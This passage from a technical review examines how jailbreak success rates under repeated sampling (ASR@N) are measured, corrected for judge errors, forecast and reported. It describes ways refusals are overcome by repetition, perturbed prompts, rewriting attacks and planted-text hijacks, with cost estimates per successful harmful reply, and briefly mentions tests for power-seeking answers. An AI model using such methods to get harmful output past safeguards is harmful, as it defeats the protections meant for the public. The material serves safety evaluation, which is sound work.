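This works well when p is much larger than f. Suppose instead that a judge flags 0.55% of replies to a request and catches 90% of harmful ones. If f is 0.50%, p is about 0.056% and the chance of a success in 1,000 attempts is 43%. If f is 0.45%, the chance is 67%, and if f is 0.55%, it is zero. Measuring an f of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points takes about 20,000 replies that people have confirmed as safe.

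Researchers have also corrected ASR@N directly, with very different results. Beyer and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one flagged reply per request was real, apparently treating the errors as independent. This lowered ASR@50 only from 65% to 62% under gradient search on Llama 3.1 8B. *A Coin Flip for Safety* instead multiplied ASR by precision, which moved the perturbed-copy attack from first place to last in one comparison. Multiplying Beyer and colleagues' 65% by their precision of 54% would give 35%. Multiplication is correct if all the flags on a request are right or wrong together, so the two methods give a range for the corrected ASR@N that accounts only for false positives. Beyer and colleagues' single-reply corrections are less trustworthy, because they imply a precision of about 79% instead of the 59% measured in the audit.

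Estimating the error rate from the curve avoids human labels but does not work well. When Biroli added a constant false-positive rate to the model for Qwen2.5 3B, the best fit was 0.3%, while the audit implies an average of about 4%. A constant rate applies to every request, so it cannot exceed the rate at which the judge flags the hardest one, about 0.9%. The fit therefore counts every false positive above that shared minimum as a real success.

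## What the curves do and do not show about real risk

Even with a perfect judge, ASR@N would not measure risk. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines risk as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with its severity. ASR@N covers only part of the likelihood and leaves out how many people ask, whether they can tell a good reply from a bad one, and what they can do with a good one.

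### The case for large budgets

Feng and colleagues argue that ASR@N at large N is a better measure of operational risk than ASR@1, because attackers can automate thousands of attempts in parallel. This applies especially to open-weight models, which attackers can run on private computers, without a hosting service that might notice the same refused request being sent 10,000 times.

Each attempt also takes little compute. Beyer and colleagues calculate that less than 0.01% of the computation in a standard gradient search goes to sampling the one reply at the end.

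The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a recent open-weight model, occasionally refused its cybersecurity tasks, but that a small number of repeat attempts was enough to overcome this. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. That figure does not isolate the effect of repetition, because it also reflects the attackers' skill.

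The argument about private computers is weaker for the largest models. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article about a pilot benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, points out that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too large for home hardware. Most people would have to use such a model through a hosting company, which could monitor them, though the article warns that a host in a permissive country might choose not to.

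### One persistent person and many casual ones

A harmful reply that is very unlikely for any one person can be almost certain across a large population. If p is 0.00001, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful reply. If people together send a million such requests, the expected number of harmful replies is ten, and the chance of none is about 0.005%.

The number of people who get a harmful reply also depends on how many times each person tries. Suppose a million people each choose a request at random from a test set. One model has a 5% chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the request, while another always complies with 5% of requests and never with the rest. If everyone sends their request once, about 50,000 people get a harmful reply from either model. If everyone sends it ten times, the number rises to about 401,000 on the first model and stays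 at about 50,000 on the second. ASR@k is therefore the right measure for a population in which everyone asks k times, and ASR@10,000 describes only people willing to make 10,000 attempts.

The total number of harmful replies depends on the average p, which depends mostly on the easiest requests, while the failure curve at large N depends on the hardest ones. Two models can therefore have very different curves at N = 10,000 and still give the public the same number of harmful replies.

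### Forecasting rare replies at deployment scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study how a developer who has tested a few hundred queries can predict what will happen when users send many more. They forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest p among n queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold.
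- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful reply when each query gets one reply. It equals 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where p_i is the value of p for query i.

Their method uses the ten tested queries with the highest p and assumes that the lowest −ln p among n queries falls as a power of n. For example, suppose the highest p is 0.00001 among 100 queries and 0.0001 among 1,000. The lowest −ln p has then fallen by 20%, from 11.5 to 9.2. Each further tenfold increase in n would lower it by another 20%, so the highest p would be about 0.0006 among 10,000 queries and 0.003 among 100,000.

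Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of worst-query risk, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The remaining 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. An alternative method that assumed a log-normal distribution of barriers had a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

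These results come from closed Claude models. To save computation, most tests measured the probability of one harmful answer instead of every possible one. A smaller test sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. In that test, the method was right 75% of the time about when the highest p would exceed 0.5.

The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past usage or a small public trial. A developer of open-weight models can do this only for its own hosted service, because it does not see what people ask downloaded copies. It may not know how many queries those copies receive, which the forecast requires.

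### Recognising the successful reply

A single harmful reply among many attempts helps a user only if they can identify it. Someone who lacks the knowledge to answer a technical question may also be unable to tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 replies, one is correct, nine are plausible but wrong, and the rest are refusals or obvious nonsense. The table compares an expert who always recognises the correct reply with a novice who picks one of the plausible replies at random.

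| Replies sampled | Expert ends up with a correct reply | Novice ends up with a correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 10% |

The novice's chance of success cannot rise above 10%, because extra attempts don't increase the share of answers that are correct. ASR@N describes the chance of success for the expert, who probably needs the model's help less.

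Even specialists can take a long time to recognise a good answer. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise assessed replies to 173 hazardous scientific questions, taking about an hour and a half per assessment. They agreed only moderately on how harmful a reply was overall, at 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed more on whether someone could carry out the instructions (0.81) and whether the reply added to public knowledge (0.77).

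An attacker doesn't need to be as thorough as a research assessor, and for some harms anyone can recognise a successful output, such as a threatening message or a convincing piece of false news. For other harms, the attacker can test the result. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint team from the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave the open-weight model Kimi K3 ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once. Someone running such an attack would know which attempt had worked, so repetition would help even a novice. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and those of a real network might detect the failed attempts and block later ones.

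The recognition problem therefore makes large-N success rates much weaker evidence of real risk when a request asks for technical instructions that are hard to test, such as those for working with dangerous substances. It matters much less for abusive text, or for code that can be tested by running it.

### Whether a harmful reply is useful or new

*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from a jailbreak to real harm into four stages: getting past the refusal, receiving useful information, acting on it, and causing the harm. ASR@N measures the first stage and, with a strict judge, part of the second. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that an automated score does not establish that any harm occurred.

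Some replies that judges count as successes are useless. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which graded successful replies a second time for severity, found that some only restated the task. An attack can also make the answers worse. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the best public jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in the model's replies to malicious cybersecurity requests. CAISI's biology test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer would score as highly as an equally detailed correct one.

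Measures of usefulness also have problems. Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on 120 unaltered requests from each of four test sets. On AdvBench the success rate was 28% and the usefulness score was 5%, which they take as evidence that many apparent successes are uninformative. But on the other three sets the usefulness score was higher than the success rate, and on HarmBench the usefulness score was 36% while the success rate was 0%. A reply can hardly be useful for a harmful purpose if the model did not comply, so at least one of the two measures must be unreliable on those sets.

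A harmful reply may also contain only information that a search engine would provide. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) accounts for this when estimating expected harm. It multiplies the number of attempted real-world attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. If 1,000 people a year attempt an attack that works 1% of the time without a model and 1.2% of the time with one, the model accounts for two of the twelve expected successes.

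Tech Against Terrorism tested the objection that models only repeat what a search engine would find. It had software search the web for each request, then graded how far the model's reply went beyond the search results. It tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Fifteen gave at least one reply about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond those results. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. Each model had one attempt at each request, so repeated sampling could raise these numbers but not lower them.

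This is good evidence that "it's all online anyway" is not a general answer, but it doesn't show how much the replies would help in practice. The benchmark graded nearly 2,500 replies, or about 90 per model, and counting models with at least one such reply magnifies grading errors, as ASR@N does. Safety training had also been removed from two of the models. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that small amounts of help can add up over a long exchange, especially for someone who is radicalising alone. That is plausible, but the pilot could not test it because it used single questions.

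Li and colleagues distinguish two ways a reply can add to what a search engine provides. It can supply a fact that is hard to find, or it can combine facts that are easy to find but hard to put together. A judge that checks facts one at a time would miss the second kind, so the search-engine objection can also lead evaluators to underestimate the added risk.

### Test requests and real requests

Test sets weight every request equally, but people send some requests more often than others. Suppose people send one request 900,000 times with p = 0.0001, and another 1,000 times with p = 0.05. The expected number of harmful replies is 90 + 50 = 140. A test set containing both requests has an average p of about 2.5%, and multiplying that by the 901,000 requests would give an estimate of more than 22,000 harmful replies.

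Chen and colleagues compared the prompts in four test sets with harmful prompts from two large collections of real conversations. A language model rated how hard each request would be to carry out, from 1 (very easy) to 5, and people checked the ratings. The real prompts averaged 1.35 in one collection and 1.13 in the other. The test sets averaged between 1.5 and 2.1, with AdvBench and HarmBench highest. The test requests are therefore harder to carry out, on average, than the harmful requests people usually make.

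The measured rates could therefore be too low for the harms people most often seek. Chen and colleagues found that models refuse schemes that are hard to carry out more reliably than easy ones. Among requests of severity 3 on a scale of 0 to 5, one open-weight model complied with 34% of the easiest and none of the hardest. However, the two collections come from public chat services, and people who download a model to avoid monitoring may ask for different things.

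Compliance depends on a request's wording as well as its subject. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, changing the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, with the technical content unchanged. Models might not refuse at all if a task doesn't look harmful. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cybersecurity requests, but it never refused during ten tasks in which it had to develop working software exploits. For such tasks, the model's skill limits an attacker, and a curve of refusals against N doesn't measure that skill.

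### What a success costs

A success takes 1/p attempts on average, so if each reply contains L tokens and each token costs c, the average cost per success is Lc/p. AISI estimates that a cybersecurity test run of 100 million tokens currently costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, or $0.46 and about $0.012 per million tokens. The table applies these prices to replies of 500 tokens. The values of p are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for these two models.

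| p | Average attempts per success | Cost at GLM-5.2's price | Cost at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | $0.02 | less than $0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | $2.30 | $0.06 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | $23 | $0.60 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | $230 | $6 |

For a 95% chance of at least one success, the budget must be about three times as large.

These cost estimates are probably too low, because much of a long test run consists of repeated input, which is billed at a discount. In its own token budgets, CAISI weights repeated input at as little as 2% of new output. If prices follow the same ratio, new output could cost up to 50 times the average, which would raise the figures for p = 0.00001 to about $1,150 and $30. Models that reason at length before answering also produce far more than 500 tokens. Even so, a determined person could afford most of the budgets in the table.

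Finding the successful reply is likely to take more effort than generating it. Skimming 100,000 replies at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours. If software discarded 99% of them as refusals, skimming the rest would take under three hours, but someone would still have to check the plausible ones. In Biroli's audit, about one in 50 of the replies that only Granite Guardian had flagged on the hardest requests was harmful. Checking 50 replies would take more than 70 hours at the pace of Li and colleagues' assessors.

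An attacker may prefer to find one method that works repeatedly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures a model's safeguards by the expected cost of finding a jailbreak that succeeds on at least a set share of the requests in a subject area. That cost is spread over every later use of the jailbreak, whereas a lucky reply to one request doesn't help with the next. Repeated sampling is therefore most attractive to someone who wants a single answer.

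### What the curves are useful for

People who have the weights can also modify the model, so they may be able to get more from it than a sampling curve shows. CAISI therefore treats its prompt-based results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse.

The curves are more useful for comparing versions of the same model. If a developer trains a model in two ways and tests both with the same requests, settings and judge, many of the objections above apply equally to both versions. *Depth, Not Breadth* provides some evidence for this. On three open-weight models, it compared the share of successes that contained something a person could act on, with and without a defence. The share changed by only −2.1, −3.5 and +2.6 percentage points with the defence, so for these models a lower success rate did mean fewer usable answers.

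Comparisons between different models are less reliable. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that a metric that counted some refusals as successful attacks overstated harm by different amounts on two closed models. After people checked the replies, the rate of real harm was 45.8% on GPT-4o and zero on Claude Sonnet 4. Models word refusals differently, and a judge may misread one style more often than another. This can also affect comparisons between two versions of one model if the new training changes how it refuses.

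The curves can also help estimate casual misuse, by people who make a few attempts with ordinary settings and give up if they fail. The beginning of the curve is the relevant part here and the easiest to measure. In Beyer and colleagues' test, the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 12% with one reply to 31% with ten. Casual users are unlikely to alter the model or write sophisticated attacks, so this result is closer to what they would experience, though the rates still need to be weighted by what people actually ask.

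Measuring the risk of accidental harm, where nobody is trying to misuse the model, requires a test set of ordinary requests. In a similar test, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts for everyday assistants in areas such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely each was to make a model choose power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. A model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open conversation.

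### How far the evidence reaches

Most models with measured curves have fewer than 30 billion parameters. *Depth, Not Breadth* includes Llama 3.3 70B, but the leading open-weight models are far larger and more capable. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as leading closed models released four to seven months before it.

A curve from an 8-billion-parameter model might overstate how often a leading model fails and understate how serious each failure is. Larger models may follow their safety training more consistently, which would lower p. When they do comply with a harmful request, their answers are more likely to be correct, which makes each failure more serious. In *HarmProfile*, a dataset of safety failures in leading models, the failures become more harmful and varied as capability increases.

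The government assessments cover much more capable models, but none measures how often a leading open-weight model gives a harmful answer when someone repeats the same request hundreds or thousands of times. AISI gave models five attempts at each of its shorter cybersecurity tasks and ten runs on the simulated network, but only to measure their skill. CAISI plotted a success rate against the number of attempts for attacks that hijack a model through text planted in emails or documents. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models and fewer than the US closed ones. However, the result is not a sampling curve, because an automated system searched for stronger attacks between attempts, and it covers only one task.

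Language is another limit. Biroli warns that models may behave differently in languages other than the one tested, and may be easier to jailbreak in some of them.

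## How to report success rates across budgets and temperatures

An evaluator who saves the judge's label for every reply can later calculate the success rate for any number of samples, up to the number of attempts made at each request. This calculation requires only the number of attempts (n) and successes (c) for each request.

### From saved labels to a curve

One way to get ASR@10 from 20 attempts is to use only the first ten, but this wastes half the data and makes the answer depend on the order of the replies. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, avoid both problems with the estimator introduced earlier:

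1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

The fraction is the share of possible N-attempt selections that contain only failures. Each selection contains only failures with probability (1 − p)^N, so the expected share is also (1 − p)^N and the estimate is unbiased. Chen and colleagues found that the simpler method, substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives estimates that are too low even when n is more than five times N.

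The binomial coefficients can be too large for a computer to handle, so software usually multiplies (1 − N/i) for i from n − c + 1 to n, which gives the same fraction. If a request has 3 successes in 20 attempts, the fraction at N = 5 is (13/18) × (14/19) × (15/20), or 0.399, so the estimated chance of success is 60.1%. The table applies the formula to five requests with 20 attempts each.

| Successes in 20 attempts | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
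|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 15% | 60.1% | 89.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average (ASR@N) | 16% | 36.9% | 47.9% | 60% |

Averaging across requests has to come after calculating ASR@10 for each request. Pooling the 16 successes in 100 attempts and using p = 0.16 for every request would instead give an ASR@10 of 82.5%.

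The last column is the least reliable. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) points out that when N equals n, each request counts as 100% or 0%, depending on whether any attempt succeeded. In the example, one successful reply to the third request adds 20 points to ASR@20 but only 10 to ASR@10. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making two to four times as many attempts as the largest N in the curve. The paper bounds the noise by assuming that every request has the p that makes its estimate least stable. For 100 requests, this gives a 95% margin of about 10 points when n = N, 6 when n = 2N and 4 when n = 4N.

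For N above n, an evaluator needs one of the forecasting methods described earlier.

### How uncertain the curve is

Those margins cover only the luck of the attempts. A second source of error is the choice of requests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how they combine. With M requests and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

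(V_between + V_within / K) / M

V_between is the variance of p across requests, and V_within is the variance of a single attempt's outcome on a given request, averaged over requests. More attempts per request shrink only the V_within term. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. With 100 requests, the 95% margin of error on ASR@1 is then 9.8 points with one attempt each and 5.7 points with 1,000 attempts each, and further attempts barely reduce it.

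Evaluators often estimate such a margin with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the result. If an evaluator with 1,000 attempts per request resampled only the attempts, the margin in this example would be 0.25 points. That margin measures how much the result would change if someone reran the same 100 requests. It does not measure how much the result would change with other requests of the same kind, which are usually what readers care about.

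The evaluator should therefore draw M requests at random with replacement, keep all the attempts at each request together, and recalculate the curve. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results at each N form the interval. *PersistBench* (2026) resamples whole prompts this way because replies to the same prompt are not independent.

*CodeLift* (2026) also resamples only its tasks, and describes the resulting intervals as holding the sampled attempts fixed. Each resample reuses the same attempts, but by Miller's formula the observed spread between requests already includes the noise from those attempts. Resampling the attempts separately is still useful because it shows how much of the uncertainty more attempts could remove. In the example above, more attempts could remove almost none of it, so the evaluator should add requests instead.

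Near-duplicate requests need the same treatment as repeated attempts. Miller recalculated the standard error on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. It rose from 0.44 points, with the questions treated as independent, to 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. The two dozen requests for bomb-making instructions in AdvBench could have a similar effect, so an evaluator who keeps them should draw them as one group. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates standard errors for grouped data.

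Resampling can't give a useful confidence interval when no request has succeeded, because every resample gives 0%. A Wilson interval, which Larsen used for the share of requests whose label changed, still works. For 0 successful requests out of 100, it runs from 0% to 3.7%.

Comparisons between two models are more precise when both receive the same requests, because the hard requests tend to be the same for both. If ρ is the correlation between their scores on individual requests, the standard error of the difference is

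√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

Suppose two models are tested on the same requests, and each model's ASR has a standard error of 4 points. The 95% margin of error on the difference is 11.1 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing, but 7.8 points if the evaluator accounts for it and the two ASR estimates have a correlation of 0.5. A 9-point gap is therefore statistically significant only in the paired analysis. To preserve the pairing in a bootstrap, the evaluator draws the same requests for both models in each resample.

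Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise because it changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the variance between questions. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which p, the probability of a correct answer, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at T = 1. Greedy decoding turns every p into 0 or 1, which removes the noise within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4.

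### What zero successes mean

A request with no successes gets an estimate of 0% at every N, but its per-attempt success probability p may not be zero. If p were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. The 95% upper confidence bound on p after 300 failures is therefore about 1%. With p at 1%, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

If a request fails n times in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on p, its chance of success per attempt, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The limit on its chance of success in N attempts is 1 − 0.05^(N/n). Bringing that limit below 5% at N = 100 takes about 5,840 failures in a row. Most experiments are therefore too small to show that a request is safe against even 100 attempts.

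The limit applies to one request at a time. If 40 requests in a test set each have no success in 300 attempts, it would be wrong to assign all of them a p of 1%. Only about one in 20 requests with that p would have no success in 300 attempts, so most of the 40 probably have a much smaller p. Counting the 40 as zeros does not bias the average over the test set. The estimate is too low for requests that succeeded less often than expected and too high for those that succeeded more often, and these errors cancel on average.

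A report should give the number of requests with no success and the number of attempts at each, and describe those requests as "no success in 300 attempts" instead of "safe".

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together are enough to justify a comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Medical researchers would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients they had. Comparing ASR@392 with ASR@1, as in the Llama 2 example at the start, is the same kind of mistake. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the gradient search 392 attempts too, using 392 of the 500 prompts it had produced, one at each step.

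To make the underlying quantity explicit, they ask evaluators to define three things before testing:

- what counts as a success
- which population of requests the test set represents
- what the attacker can know, change and spend

Their second condition, measurement validity, requires the test to measure this quantity accurately. Using the same judge for both models does not guarantee this. Suppose two models each comply half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, the measured rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second model, its measured rate is 46%, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge.

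A test set can also include requests that don't clearly violate the policy it is meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" requests that a large comparison of jailbreaks had treated as violations of OpenAI's usage policy. They considered one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly permitted. They also caution against comparing success rates between categories of harm, since nobody has checked that the requests in each category are equally difficult.

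Their experiment shows how the first condition affects claims about temperature. They drew 49 replies from Llama 2 chat models to each of 100 requests under each of 49 decoding configurations. The single-reply success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, p fell for many requests, but it rose from practically zero to a small positive value for even more. The claim that higher temperatures make the model easier to jailbreak was therefore true at N = 49 but mostly false at N = 1.

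### Matching the number of attempts

The Vicuna 7B comparison described earlier shows how much unequal budgets can matter. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of attempts, the rewriting attack went from leading the fictional-scenario attack by 32 points to trailing it by 50. With 50 requests, both gaps are more than three standard errors, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the reversal. However, Nguyen and colleagues ran each set-up only once and do not claim statistical significance.

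The reversal does not isolate the effect of N, because the rewriting attack also went from five searches of up to five steps each to one such search. A single search may start badly and continue in an unpromising direction, while five searches have five chances to start well. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could run one search of 25 steps and five searches of one step each, and compare them with the two original arrangements.

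"Number of replies" also needs a definition. In the first set-up, the rewriting attack generated up to 25 replies but chose its result from the five final replies. The target model also rewrote the prompts and checked for refusals. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results at several budgets and counting the other model calls separately.

Every attack also needs a baseline of unmodified requests with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies from Llama 2 7B at T = 2 for each of 160 unmodified requests and got an ASR of 83%. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which allowed about 50 attempts, reported an ASR on this model of 88% for the best jailbreak and less than 60% for most. The two studies used different judges, and some of the 160 requests are not really harmful, such as a question about using adult dating apps. The 83% is therefore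 an unreliable measure of harm, but it gives strong reason to doubt that most of those jailbreaks did better than repeating the unmodified request.

### Best, average and combined results

Most attacks have settings of their own, and authors often report only the most successful combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures. The variant sensitivity measure describes how far the best configuration is above the average one:

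VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded.

One study tested an attack in which a second model revises the prompt. It used 100 HarmBench requests and nine configurations, which combined three instruction templates with one, two or three rounds of revision. On Mistral 7B, the best configuration had an attack success rate (ASR) of 69%, and the mean was 39.7%. The VSM, which is the gap between the best and mean ASR divided by the best, was therefore 0.425. At least one configuration succeeded on 88% of the requests (the union coverage), so the best configuration alone would have missed at least 19 requests that another one reached.

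Readers cannot work out union coverage from the separate success rates. Two configurations that each succeed on half the requests could together cover anywhere from 50% to 100% of them, depending on how much their successes overlap. This is another reason to publish results for each request.

Union coverage has a problem: it also grows with the total number of attempts. With three rounds of revision, the three templates together had three searches per request, while the best template had one. Three searches with the best template would have reached 97% if each had an independent 69% chance of success on every request, and 69% if the result for each request never changed. The union of 88% lies between these figures, so we can't tell whether different templates succeed on different requests or whether three searches are better than one. Running the best template three times would help to distinguish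 these explanations.

The problem is larger in their second experiment, which used 36 configurations of an attack that disguises requests with a letter code. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best configuration reached 17% with one reply per request, and the union of all 36 configurations reached 43% with 36 replies per request. The 43% is a fair description of what someone could achieve with those 36 attempts, but comparing it with 17% mixes the effect of varying the configuration with the effect of making more attempts.

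The VSM has a different weakness, because adding poor configurations raises it. On Mistral 7B, the same attack had a best ASR of 81% and a VSM of 0.80 over all 36 configurations. Six of these, including the best one, left every letter unchanged. Over those six, the mean ASR was 65.7% and the VSM was only 0.19. Authors therefore need to list the configurations they tried and explain why they chose them.

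The best temperature can depend on the number of attempts, N. In Chen and colleagues' programming tests, one model did best at T = 0.2 with one attempt and at T = 0.8 with 100 attempts. A curve that uses the best temperature at each N would combine several experiments, so evaluators should plot a separate curve for each temperature.

### What a report needs

Nguyen and colleagues give a detailed list of records that would let someone else check a result. For a test of repeated sampling, the most important are:

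- The success rate at several values of N, such as 1, 10 and 100, with intervals, for each temperature.
- The text of every request, with its number of attempts and successes under each setting.
- The temperature and all truncation settings, including the order in which the software applies them.
- The system prompt and the chat template, which is the markup that separates the user's message from the model's reply.
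- The maximum reply length and the share of replies that reached it.
- The software version, number format, batch size and seeds. Nguyen and colleagues list a seed of 0 for their settings, yet their 100 replies to each request varied, so the software probably did not restart from that seed each time. Recording how the seed changes between replies would remove the doubt.
- The stopping rule, along with any failed calls and retries. If sampling stopped at the first success, the subset formula does not apply, and the evaluator should report the share of requests whose first success came within N attempts.
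- A baseline of unmodified requests with the same settings and number of attempts, as well as a single-attempt baseline.
- The judge's version, instructions and threshold, the results of a human audit, and whether the same judge also guided the attack.
- The computation used, including calls to models that write or judge prompts.

Larsen is a good example of several of these. The paper lists the four temperatures, the five seeds (42 to 46), the inference software and the rule for removing near-duplicate requests, and gives intervals for each model's results.

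### An example with invented numbers

The entries and results below are invented. They describe a test of whether perturbed requests jailbreak an imaginary chat model more often than the originals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-Chat 8B, version 1.0, BF16 |
| Requests | 200 from HarmBench, near-duplicates removed, full list published |
| Attempts | 400 per request under each of three conditions, 240,000 replies in total |
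| Perturbed copies | A new copy for every reply |
| Decoding | T = 0.7 or T = 1, no truncation |
| Prompt format | Developer's chat template, no system prompt |
| Reply length | Up to 512 tokens, a limit that 6% of replies reached |
| Software and seeds | Version and batch size recorded, a different recorded seed for every reply |
| Stopping rule | None; all 400 attempts completed, no failed calls |
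| Judge | Fine-tuned classifier, threshold 0.5, not used to choose the copies |
| Computation | 50 million tokens, 6 GPU-hours for replies and 9 for judging |

| Condition | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | Requests with a flagged reply in 400 | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, T = 0.7 | 3% (2–5%) | 11% (7–15%) | 24% (18–30%) | 66 | 60 |
| Original wording, T = 1 | 4% (2–6%) | 16% (12–20%) | 33% (27–39%) | 88 | 79 |
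| Perturbed copies, T = 1 | 4% (3–5%) | 26% (22–30%) | 71% (65–77%) | 176 | 161 |

The brackets give 95% intervals from 2,000 resamples of the requests. The ASR columns use the judge's labels, and the last column counts requests for which a person confirmed at least one flagged reply. The auditors also read 500 randomly chosen unflagged replies and found two harmful ones. The original wording succeeded on 5 of the 200 requests with one greedy reply per request.

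At T = 1, requests in their original wording and perturbed copies had the same success rate with one attempt, but with 100 attempts the rate for perturbed copies was 38 percentage points higher (paired interval 31 to 45). At the same temperature, the judge flagged no replies to 112 of the originally worded requests in 400 attempts each. For any one of these requests, that result is still consistent with a probability of up to 0.75% that the judge flags a given reply, or up to 53% that it flags at least one in 100.
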